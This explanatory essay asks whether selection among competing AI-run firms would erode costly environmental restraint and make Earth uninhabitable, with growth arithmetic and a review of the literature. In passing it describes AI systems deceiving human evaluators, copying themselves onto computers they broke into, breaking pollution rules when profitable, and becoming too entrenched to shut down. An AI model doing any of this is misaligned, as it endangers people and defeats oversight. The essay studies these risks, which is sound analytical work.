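# Competition among AI firms and the loss of costly environmental restraint

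## The argument and its premises

An AI firm is a company that is run by AI systems and reinvests its earnings in more machines and more copies of its own AI. No company fully fits this description yet, but people who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence have asked what would happen to the Earth if many such firms competed with nobody in charge. They worry about habitability, the physical conditions that biological humans need to live, such as breathable air, drinkable water, land that grows food, and temperatures that a body can bear. Machines can do without most of these. One argument is that the firms that spend least on keeping the Earth habitable would grow fastest, so care for habitability would fade out of the economy without anyone choosing that.

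Suppose two AI firms are alike except that one practises environmental restraint, which means that it spends resources, or forgoes gains, to keep air, water, land and temperature fit for humans. This careful firm filters the exhaust of its smelters, puts less waste heat into a river than the river could carry off, and leaves some good farmland unbuilt. Its rival does none of this. If restraint lowers the careful firm's growth rate by a tenth, it doubles in size nine times while its rival doubles ten times. If they start at the same size, the careful firm holds a third of their combined size after the rival's tenth doubling and about 3 per cent after its fiftieth (our arithmetic, with the one-tenth figure chosen for illustration). The careful firm keeps growing throughout, and is 512 times its original size when the rival has doubled ten times, but the share of industry that practises restraint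 falls from half to very little.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Firms differ in how much environmental restraint they practise.
2. Firms pass the difference on. When a firm copies its AI or opens a new site, the copy follows the same policy.
3. Restraint slows growth.
4. The firm that practises restraint pays for it alone, while the benefit falls on everybody.
5. Nothing outside the competition stops it.

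Conclusion: restraint shrinks until the Earth is no longer habitable for humans.

The premises about difference, inheritance and growth together describe selection, which is a change in a population's make-up because some heritable types grow or survive better than others. This definition doesn't mention genes, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, call natural selection "substrate-neutral". They give the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for it: the members of a population vary, some variants do better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. For AI firms, the "parent" is a lineage, a line of AI systems or firms that pass on the same policy when they copy themselves. The resemblance matters because if every new copy got its environmental policy at random, half of a careless firm's offspring would still be careful, however much the firm grew.

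An example with our own numbers illustrates the premise about private cost and shared benefit. One of a hundred equal firms spends $1 million on filters, and the cleaner air saves the hundred firms a total of $5 million in corrosion and dust damage. The firm that paid gets $50,000 of that back. If all hundred paid, each would spend $1 million and save $5 million, so every firm would prefer this to nobody paying. But each firm would do better still if it paid nothing and the other ninety-nine bought filters. Economists call clean air in this situation a public good, and they call the temptation to let others provide it the free-rider problem.

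Selection makes this worse than the ordinary free-rider problem. Careful and careless firms alike gain the $50,000 in savings, so the only difference between them is the $1 million that the careful firm spent. A firm could be right that restraint pays off for industry as a whole and still lose ground by practising it.

Good intentions do not solve the problem either. If several AI systems all care about humans to some degree, a gift from one also serves what the others care about, so each prefers that another gives. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), in every equilibrium (a state in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone) an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The AI that cares most therefore gives first, and if restraint also slows growth, the most caring firm falls furthest behind.

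Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the firms benefit from a habitable Earth. A machine economy might gain nothing from topsoil or from oxygen, which also corrodes metal. In that case only humans would benefit from restraint, and even if the firms agreed perfectly among themselves, they would have no reason to practise it unless some of them cared about people or people paid them for it.

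The argument also depends heavily on the premise that nothing stops the competition. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants might use up their environment as fast as they could, or might seek "minimal disturbance and sustainable development", and thought that the mix would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. Governments are the obvious coordinators, but in the model of *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), sanctions fail against an AI far stronger than any human government. Where the AI has only local power, people can leave for a rival, and the threat of leaving can limit how much the AI takes. This threat protects people much better against theft than against pollution, since the rival's territory has the same atmosphere.

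Humans might also have some leverage without governing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans helping AI systems recover from shocks, which favours the systems aligned with them. As the number of AI systems grows, each can expect less human help, and the share of aligned behaviour that best serves growth falls or stays level. Whether alignment eventually vanishes depends on whether the AI population can keep growing once human help is scarce. The premise therefore requires that the firms no longer need humans, as well as that there is no world government.

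### The production web

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the argument with a story in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the story, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another, and with robotic manufacturers they form a "production web" that needs no outside input. The human staff leave with generous severance. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has suffered harm. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time people are sure, the facilities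 are too well defended and too entangled with basic needs to shut down. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen run down until humans can no longer survive.

Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or become insignificant. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. He says "competitive pressure to produce" drives the story, whoever is producing.

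The story supports the numbered argument less than it first appears to. The companies that fall behind are the ones reluctant to automate, and the story includes no company that pays to protect the air. The loss of land, water and oxygen is mentioned only in the closing sentence, without explaining which process uses them up. The companies' true objectives also came from training and are opaque, so a reader could blame machines with the wrong objectives as easily as competition. Critch accepts both descriptions and draws a different remedy from each. The first is to give all the agents strong preferences against human extinction, and the second is to reduce the competitive pressure. He thinks both are probably necessary.

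Still, the story makes explicit that the premises don't require any firm to dislike people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which nearly all humans die by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The argument about restraint belongs in the category for unintended deaths. A careless firm may want only to make cheap steel, and an inspector who read every firm's plans might find no plan for harming anyone. *The convergent dynamic we missed* makes the general point by distinguishing internal optimisation, in which a system works towards goals it represents, from external selection, in which the surroundings determine which systems persist, whatever their goals.

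*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes companies under growing pressure to move extraction and processing to regions with weaker environmental protection as resources become scarce and expensive. It concludes that even recycling businesses adopt AI to cut costs, not to help the environment. This is decent evidence that restraint costs money. It doesn't show that careful companies lose market share, and it offers little evidence about inheritance, because human managers make these choices and could choose differently next year.

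### Lost share, lost restraint, lost humans

The conclusion combines three claims, and evidence for any one of them is weak evidence for the others. The first is that restraint loses share, meaning that careful firms make up a falling fraction of the economy. The second is that restraint disappears, meaning that no firm practises it any more. The third is that humans die out as a result, which would happen only if the careless economy did enough physical damage to kill them.

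In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguished losing share from disappearing. He considered agents that keep consciousness and hobbies while competing with agents that only work. The agents with hobbies might run out of resources and go extinct, or they might carry on indefinitely, "perhaps in undiminished numbers", while their fraction of the world's wealth dwindled. Bostrom doubted that they could keep stronger competitors from seizing their property forever, though he allowed that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the loss to resources they had never owned. So a difference in growth rates can shrink a careful firm's share, but eliminating the firm also takes theft, war, or rivals who bid up the price of land and energy until it can't afford to operate. Nothing like that happens in the two-firm example, and the careful firm grows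 for as long as there is room to grow.

Bostrom's agents could enjoy their hobbies on their own property, but a careful firm shares an atmosphere with its neighbours and cannot keep out their heat and dust. Humans could therefore die out while careful firms still existed and were even still expanding. Whether humans survive depends on the total damage, and the careful firms' share matters only because it affects that total. For the same reason, people might survive long after the last careful firm had gone if a thoroughly careless economy stopped growing at a modest size or put most of its heavy industry off the planet.

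The literature offers less on this final step than on the others. Critch and Tsimerman describe regions where farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, where pollution toxic to humans rises because it doesn't harm machines, and where most people starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture. This mechanism is more specific than running out of oxygen, but they present it as a possible scenario and don't estimate how much land the machines would take. *Substrate Needs Convergence* goes much further, setting out a theory that evolutionary pressure on self-sufficient machine systems ends in an Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and that no such system could be compatible with that life even in principle. If that were right, differences between careful and careless firms would hardly matter, because no policy would be enough to keep Earth habitable. The numbered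 argument relies on weaker claims, and its premises can be checked one at a time.

### Where the reasoning comes from

The reasoning began with Hanson (1998), who argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that if space colonists vary enough and nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed territory, selection will eventually determine how those at the frontier behave. Bostrom then asked whether selection among minds might eliminate everything people value in them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. Because copying is cheap, he expected owners to make more emulations until wages just covered the rent on their hardware. At that point, even a modest edge in productivity would let one lineage outbid the rest. Economists call such a population Malthusian, after Thomas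 Malthus, because it grows until its members earn only what they need to survive and be replaced.

Dan Hendrycks applied this reasoning to AI development in 2023. As Boudry and Friederich report it, he claimed that advanced AI in a competitive economy will meet Lewontin's conditions. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi (2023) gave the name "evolutionary future" to an outcome that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of crops fed more people, and the larger populations tended to win fights over land.

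The premises have to be tested in different ways. Whether a small cost of restraint matters depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what growth rewards, since a race into space or a contest between very patient owners may favour something other than environmental carelessness on Earth. Variation and inheritance depend on how AI systems are built and copied, and on how competition has already affected traits that earn nothing. The premise that the benefit of restraint is shared has biological precedents in populations that evolved to destroy what they lived on, but human customers who paid for clean air could make the benefit private again. The premise that nothing intervenes fails if a single power wins early enough. The step from a small share to none assumes a return to subsistence, which two centuries of rising incomes and falling birth rates seem to contradict. Whether humans would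 then die depends on heat, land and air.

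## How a small cost of restraint shrinks a firm's share

The fall in the careful firm's share in the two-firm example follows from a general formula that uses only two growth rates. Suppose careless firms grow at rate g and careful firms at g(1 − c), where c, the restraint cost, is the fraction of its growth rate that a firm gives up through restraint. If careless firms grow by 20 per cent a year and c is 10 per cent, careful firms grow by 18 per cent a year.

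### The replicator equation

Let x be the careful firms' share of the economy. The whole economy grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by share:

average growth = x·g(1 − c) + (1 − x)·g = g(1 − cx)

The replicator equation is the rule that a type's share grows in proportion to how far its growth rate exceeds the average. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives it for two kinds of trader, assuming that each kind's capital grows in proportion to its size but not that any trader optimises. *Levels of structural change* (2020), a study of China's economy from 1998 to 2014, applies the same equation to the shares of firms and of whole sectors. Careful firms fall short of the average by cg(1 − x), so their share changes at the rate

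dx/dt = −cg·x(1 − x)

The minus sign means that the restrained type's share falls as long as restraint costs anything and both types exist. The product x(1 − x) is largest at an even split and shrinks as either type becomes rare, so the share falls fastest at one half and then more and more slowly. Under this equation alone, restraint becomes rare but never disappears.

Average growth rises from g(1 − cx) towards g as x falls. This is a simple case of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proves that, in a population without mutation, average fitness never declines. If judged by its growth rate, the machine economy would appear to improve slightly as restraint faded.

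The arithmetic is easier with odds than with shares. If there is three times as much careless activity as careful activity, the odds against restraint are 3 to 1 and careful firms hold a quarter of the economy. Over a time t careless firms multiply in size by e^(gt) and careful firms by e^(g(1 − c)t), so the odds multiply by e^(cgt). When careless firms have doubled n times, e^(gt) equals 2^n, and the odds against restraint have therefore multiplied by

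2^(cn)

The shares depend on how many doublings there are, not on the growth rate, so it makes no difference whether a doubling takes a month or thirty years.

At odds of 100 to 1, careful firms hold about 1 per cent of the economy. If they start with half, their share falls to that level when cn reaches 6.64, because 2 to that power is 100. That takes about 664 doublings if restraint takes away 1 per cent of growth, and 66 if it takes away 10 per cent (our arithmetic, like the other worked numbers below unless we name a source). If careful firms begin with 90 per cent of the economy, the 66 doublings become 98.

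### The room for doublings

Nothing doubles 664 times, and the available energy gives a rough measure of how much growth is possible. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun, and the Earth's disc covers about 128 trillion square metres. The Earth therefore intercepts roughly 174,000 terawatts, which is about 13 doublings above present use. Multiplying the same intensity by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit gives the Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is about 44 doublings above present use.

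| Restraint cost (c) | Doublings until odds of 100 to 1 | Careful share after 13 doublings | Careful share after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 664 | 48% | 42% |
| 5% | 133 | 39% | 18% |
| 10% | 66 | 29% | 5% |
| 20% | 33 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 13 | 1% | below 0.0001% |

Careful and careless firms start with equal shares in every case. At a cost of 1 per cent, careful firms still hold nearly half of the economy by the time it captures all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The doublings in the table are those of the careless firms. The whole economy doubles slightly fewer times, but because the shares start equal, the difference is always less than one doubling.

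The count of 13 doublings is probably too low. AI firms would start with much less than humanity's whole energy use, and if they began at a thousandth of it, they would have ten more doublings. They could also learn to produce more with each unit of energy, and a thousandfold gain would add another ten. Neither correction makes a 1 per cent cost a serious threat to the careful firms' share during growth. To fit 664 doublings within the Sun's output, firms would have to produce about 10^187 times as much with each unit of energy. Even a hundred billion more stars like the Sun would add only about 37 doublings, and careful firms would finish with a 36 per cent share.

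When c is 10 per cent, by contrast, restrained firms keep a substantial minority share on Earth, but that share shrinks to about a twentieth by the time firms have claimed the Sun's output. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether c is nearer to 1 per cent or 10, and nobody has measured c for AI firms. An ordinary business expense can, however, be converted into a value of c.

### Thin margins

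AI firms grow by reinvesting what they earn, so a cost that is small relative to revenue can be large relative to profit. A firm with revenue of $100 million and a profit margin of 5 per cent has $5 million a year for new machines. If it spends 1 per cent of its revenue on filters, it has $4 million left, and its reinvestment falls by 20 per cent. At that restraint cost, a share that starts at 50 per cent falls to 14 per cent within 13 doublings. With a profit margin of 50 per cent, the same filters would reduce the firm's growth by only 2 per cent.

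Selection takes just as many years at thin margins as at wide ones, however. Suppose every firm earns a dollar of revenue a year for each dollar of capital. Filters that cost 1 per cent of revenue then take one percentage point off a firm's annual growth whether its margin is 50 per cent or 5, and in both cases the odds against restraint take about 460 years to reach 100 to 1. But the careless firm doubles about every 17 months at a 50 per cent margin and every 14 years at 5 per cent. At the higher margin, the economy doubles 13 times in 18 years, before selection has had much effect. At the lower margin, the same growth takes 180 years. If machines earned back their capital ten times a year, all these times would be a tenth as long.

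At a profit margin of 1 per cent, the filters use up the careful firm's whole profit and it stops growing. At lower margins it loses money. Competition among AI workers that anyone can copy might push margins that low, and Alchian's argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) would then apply. He held that firms with positive profits survive, whatever reasoning or luck produced those profits, and that firms making losses disappear. This is one way a firm's share can fall from small to zero, which cannot happen under the replicator equation.

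Alchian imagines travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only traffic still moving is on that road, though no traveller chose it for the petrol. If the stations move to another road, the moving traffic will be there instead, even though no traveller has changed roads. Similarly, the make-up of the AI industry can shift towards or away from carelessness while every firm keeps its original policy.

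He also insisted that a firm's success depends on its position relative to its actual competitors, since "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". If every firm buys filters, no firm loses share by buying them. The cost of restraint reduces a careful firm's share only once a careless firm exists. If restraint costs 10 per cent and the careless firm begins with a millionth of the economy, it needs about 199 doublings to draw level with the careful firms, far more than the Sun's output allows. An economy that began almost wholly careful would therefore reach its limit of growth while still mostly careful, unless careful firms switched policy or margins were very thin.

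### Selection in a full economy

Growth has to stop, or nearly stop, when firms have used all the energy and material they can reach. The restraint cost, defined so far as a fraction of the growth rate, then loses its meaning, because a tenth of zero is zero. But selection can continue without growth, because machines wear out and firms compete to replace them. Suppose that in each replacement cycle a careful firm gets 1 per cent fewer replacements per machine than a careless firm. If the two start with equal numbers of machines, the ratio of the careless firm's machines to the careful firm's grows by a factor of 1/0.99 every cycle and passes 100 to 1 after about 458 cycles.

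That is some 115 years if a cycle lasts three months, and about 1,400 years if it lasts three years. Energy limits the number of doublings, but not the number of cycles as long as the Sun shines. The figure of 48 per cent is therefore the careful firms' share when growth ends, and that share could keep shrinking for as long as the economy lasts.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* gives a faster example, in which a cycle is one round of training and deploying an AI system, and 50 cycles fit into one human generation. Systems that serve humans leave 5 per cent fewer successors per cycle than selfish ones. After one generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 0.077 of its starting value, so an even split becomes about 7 per cent helpful and 93 per cent selfish. The example assumes that shocks are rare and that humans don't favour the helpful systems. When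 humans in the model did favour them to some extent, selection against them was weaker, and simulated populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles, or about 12 to 45 human generations, to approach their long-run mix.

Both calculations suppose many competitors. Among a handful of firms, luck could easily outweigh a difference of 1 per cent.

### Whether profit turns into growth

So far we have assumed that a firm with more profit always grows faster. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) contains the best-known industry models built on this assumption. In its simulations, success makes further success more likely, and the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out of business. The industry is less concentrated when firms put their effort into imitating one another rather than innovating.

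The theory depends on more assumptions than the idea suggests. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that Nelson and Winter analysed the growth of retained earnings with fixed prices and one technology open to every firm. Under those conditions, one kind of firm is fittest whatever its rivals do. If prices respond to what firms produce, a firm's profit depends on who else is in the market, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that he tested in his dissertation Milton Friedman's claim that natural selection would leave only firms that behave as if they maximised profit, and found that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

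In real industries, a firm's productivity is only loosely linked to its growth. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Botazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2009) describes the expected mechanism, in which more productive firms earn higher margins, and where firms can't borrow freely, those margins pay for faster growth. But *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) found that manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States became more productive chiefly because firms improved, and less because more productive firms took share from less productive ones. The relationship between a firm's productivity and its growth was weak in all four countries, although selection had a stronger effect on small and medium-sized firms.

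Profit was an even weaker predictor than productivity among young American companies. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found that it played a negligible part in which of them grew and had no significant effect on which survived. Relative fitness of any kind explained only a modest part of the variation in closures. If differences in profitability barely show up in growth, the effect on growth of spending 1 per cent of revenue on filters would be very hard to detect.

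This is good evidence against assuming that a small cost directly reduces a human-run company's market share. It applies less well to AI firms, which reinvest their earnings instead of paying them out to owners.

 

AI firms might also improve faster than any human company, and a careful firm that became much better at smelting could easily cover the cost of its filters. But careless firms can improve too. If skill and restraint are unrelated, differences in skill average out over many firms, and the careful firms still bear the cost of the filters.

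### What slows selection or stops it

Selection against careful firms weakens if they do better when they are rare. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, the advantage of one behaviour shrinks as it spreads, and the two behaviours can settle into a stable mix. Suppose some factories need clean river water for their own processes, and careful firms occupy the best sites for them. Careful firms might outgrow careless ones by 2 percentage points a year while they are very rare, and lose 1 point of that advantage for every tenth of the economy they hold. The two types then grow equally fast when careful firms hold 20 per cent, and the share moves back towards that level from either side. A niche of fixed size would help less, because once careful firms had filled it, the rest of the economy would outgrow them.

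Restraint can also persist at a low level if copies sometimes differ from the original. If one in a thousand copies of careless firms turns out careful in each cycle, and careful firms leave 1 per cent fewer successors, careful firms settle at 10 per cent of the economy. If one in a thousand copies of careful firms also turns out careless, they settle at about 9 per cent. Biologists expect this kind of balance because mutations in DNA are random and roughly reversible. Harris argues that self-designing AI systems would be different, because a system might design a successor that has little in common with it, and later designs need never return to earlier ones. A lineage could stop producing careful copies, or could deliberately bring restraint back.

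The timing of the cost also matters. If a firm gives up half of its capital once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share of their combined size falls from half to a third and stays there. Filters are a recurring cost, even though a firm pays for each one only once, because every new factory needs another. A cleaner smelting process is closer to a one-time cost. The firm pays to invent it once, and if it costs no more to run than the dirty process, every later factory can use the design at no extra cost.

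### Share and damage

Human survival depends on total damage, which follows the amount of careless activity, not its share of the economy. *Levels of structural change* separates amount from share by expressing a type's growth as the sum of the whole economy's growth and the change in the type's share. In the model with two growth rates, careless firms that start as half of the economy are 4,096 times the size of the original economy after 13 doublings. They would be just as large if restraint were free, although careful firms would then keep their half of the economy forever.

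A careless minority might therefore make the Earth uninhabitable even without any selection. Suppose, for illustration, that humans can tolerate careless activity up to ten times the size of today's whole economy. Careless firms that begin as half of the economy pass that limit after a little over four doublings, and those that begin as 1 per cent pass it after ten. Converting 98 per cent of the careless firms to restraint would therefore delay passing the limit by fewer than six doublings.

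Selection does much less harm without growth. If the economy stays at its present size and careless firms go from half of it to all of it, careless activity only doubles. That could still be too much if the damage builds up over time, as it does with pollutants that persist for centuries. Careful firms also do some damage, because no filter removes waste heat.

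## Whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

The odds against restraint multiply by 2^(cn) only if each firm keeps the same environmental policy through every doubling. Human companies are not that consistent, since a new chief executive can quickly order filters or scrap them. AI firms' policies might be much more stable than those of human companies or much less, depending on how the firms copy and redesign the systems that run them.

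### Lewontin's conditions for models and for firms

*The Selfish Machine* quotes Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection, which are a little stricter than the usual summary of variation, heredity and differential reproduction. They require fitness itself to be heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more than average to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same.

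AI models seem to meet the conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, and a model that many customers want runs on more machines than one that few want. A model "reproduces" when somebody starts another copy of it or trains a successor from it. Copies are nearly identical to the original, and successors, though less similar, usually still have much in common with it because developers reuse data and methods.

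Firms are a different unit of selection from AI models. One model can run both a careful steelmaker and a careless one if the owners give it different instructions, so firms can vary even when they all license the same AI. For firms, heredity means that a firm keeps its policy as it expands. Firms mostly grow instead of having offspring, and *The Selfish Machine* lists growth without clear births, as in empires, among the marginal cases of natural selection. The lack of births hardly matters for market share, because the replicator equation tracks size rather than births.

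What does matter is how often a policy changes along the way. Harris derives the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of copying. For restraint it reads

change in average restraint = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is a firm's restraint, f is the factor by which the firm grows in a year, f̄ is the average of f across firms, and z′ is the firm's restraint a year later. The covariance is negative if restrained firms grow more slowly. The last average weights firms by their size after growth.

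Suppose z is 1 for a careful firm and 0 for a careless one. The two types start with equal shares, and careful firms grow by 18 per cent a year while careless firms grow by 20 per cent. Selection then lowers the careful share by 0.42 percentage points in the first year. If one careful firm in a hundred also abandons its policy that year, the share falls by another 0.50 points (our arithmetic, as are the other worked numbers below). If one careless firm in a hundred also takes up restraint that year, the two kinds of switching almost cancel. A 1 per cent rate of switching can therefore matter as much as a restraint cost that reduces growth from 20 to 18 per cent, and it can either raise or lower the careful share.

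### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case that AI systems will evolve and that the results will be bad. According to *The Selfish Machine*, he begins with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which he expects AI systems to meet because developers will keep and copy features of successful systems.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent's own type spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. Altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as when the beneficiary is a relative or can return the favour. Humans are not relatives of AI systems, and they will have little to offer in return once the systems surpass them in every kind of thinking. Machines can also go through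 generations far faster than any organism, so he expects selection to act quickly.

The example of a steel firm illustrates why he thinks constraints are a handicap. An AI that may break a pollution rule whenever the likely fine is smaller than the saving has all the options of an AI that must never break the rule, plus a few more. It will seldom earn less and will sometimes earn more, so owners who care about earnings will run more copies of it.

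The weak point in the argument is the step from "selection occurs" to "selection favours selfishness". Lewontin's conditions don't specify which traits selection favours. That depends on who or what determines which systems multiply.

### Domestic animals and feral ones

In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute this step. They argue that AI development resembles animal breeding more than evolution in the wild, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep, much as farmers choose which animals reproduce. A breeder can select for docility, obedience and lack of aggression. AI development satisfies Lewontin's minimal definition, but so does sheep breeding. Even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish AI if customers want AI that does what they ask.

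They add that AI developers borrow freely from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which blurs lines of descent and weakens the effect of natural selection. This is a fair point about technology, but borrowing does less to preserve environmental restraint than it might seem to. Firms copy what is profitable, such as a rival's better furnace, but a careless firm has no commercial reason to copy a careful rival's concern for the river.

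The reply works well against Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, but less well against the claim that restraint disappears, which requires only that nobody selects for restraint. A farmer who breeds cows for milk and a calm temper gets both, but doesn't select for how much manure reaches the river. Similarly, customers who select AI for obedience and cheap steel could get both, along with polluted air.

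An economy of AI firms might also have no human breeder. If the firms buy mainly from one another and decide for themselves how many copies to run, human preferences no longer determine which systems spread. Boudry and Friederich concede that something close to this could gravely endanger human societies, if superintelligent AI systems went "feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing in a truly Darwinian way.

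Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects instead that language models have no urge to survive, dominate or compete for resources. Organisms must maintain themselves or die, and natural selection gave them drives that help them do so. Language models produce outputs for other people and take their goals from the user's prompt. This may be true of a model that waits for a question, but a firm doesn't need an AI with an urge to grow, because an owner's standing instruction to reinvest all profits has the same effect on the firm's size.

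### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry returned to the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario selection arises from the open environment.

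Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had earlier developed the idea of "major transitions", rare changes such as the rise of multicellular life. There have been seven or eight in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI could become another, in which AI replaces humans or at least dominates them. One reason for concern is that such systems wouldn't have to wait for lucky mutations. According to an article in Stuff, a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code for them and add it to itself.

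In a reply letter, "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the paper overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) maintained in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong. As systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million representative trials without a failure.

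In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that breeders of AI may not understand what they are breeding, but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. The comparison is less reassuring for software, because a hidden flaw in a dog affects one animal, or at worst one litter, whereas a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy on the day of release.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers and made unauthorised copies there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. The experiments are evidence for reproduction, which is only part of what Lewontin requires. Most computer viruses also reproduce, but *The Selfish Machine* classes them as marginal cases because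 their copies don't vary.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. He takes some comfort from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and viruses often become less deadly. But an AI firm that no longer needs people would survive their disappearance, unlike a parasite, which dies if it kills all its hosts.

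### When AI systems design their successors

Neither domestic breeding nor life in the wild closely matches AI systems designing other AI systems. In Harris's model, each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its descendants.

Without further assumptions, fitness can fall indefinitely. The simplest case is a single line of programs in which each one designs a successor slightly worse than itself. No rival line exists to replace it, so fitness can decline all the way to zero. Where several lines do compete, immediate success is a poor guide to the winner. Harris uses the lineage exponent instead:

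lineage exponent = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Z(s) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of a program has after s generations, so the exponent is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation. A program that triples once but designs slow-growing successors eventually loses to one that doubles and has successors that keep doubling. Similarly, a careless firm that saves money on filters today will win in the long run only if its successors keep that advantage.

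Fitness rises reliably under a condition Harris calls η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy produces only further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness converges on the highest value that any reachable program can approach.

Suppose a program of fitness 2 makes locked copies 1 per cent of the time, and its other successors and their descendants have a fitness of only 1. One unit of the program leaves 0.02 units of locked copies and 1.98 units of other successors. The locked copies then double each generation while the rest stay constant, so the locked copies are the majority after seven more generations and almost 99 per cent of the total after thirteen.

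Harris also shows that if a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving human evaluators, and successors inherit the two independently, selection under η-locking drives both to their maximum. Boudry maintains that a deployed language model has no stake in deception, because its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is right if nobody uses its conversations to decide which model to copy or train next. If people do, Harris's result applies, whether or not the model wants anything. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement, which could still reward cheating on the test but would not specifically reward deceiving people.

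His model leaves out AI systems communicating, acting strategically, forming coalitions and merging code. AI firms that trade with and buy one another would do most of these things, so the theorems are better evidence of what can happen than of what will happen.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, ask how fast a population adapts after its surroundings change. In their model, the environment rewards one of two actions in each generation, and a lineage grows fastest if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. If one action succeeds with probability p and a lineage assigns it a fraction f of its members, the growth it loses per generation is

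p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 70 per cent and nearly everyone divides evenly, the even dividers fall behind the best lineage by about 8 per cent a generation. A best lineage that starts as a millionth of the population needs about 168 generations to become as numerous as the even dividers, and one that starts as a billionth needs about 252. Lo and Zhao prove that, in general, selection on fixed behaviour can take arbitrarily long when the best type is rare.

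Learning removes this delay, because lineages that inherit what their parents learned don't have to wait for a rare type to spread. If learning is effective enough, agents adapt even faster when they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. The replicator equation could therefore greatly underestimate how quickly restraint is lost. A careless firm that begins as a millionth of the economy might never catch up by growth alone, but careful firms could copy its policy within one round of redesign.

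Whether they would do so depends on what they are trying to improve. Lo and Zhao find that agents that evaluate their variants against the wrong target reach the wrong behaviour sooner when they search more. An AI that judges every redesign only by quarterly growth would soon drop the filters, but it might keep them indefinitely if it also considered the state of the river.

### Exact copies and guarded goals

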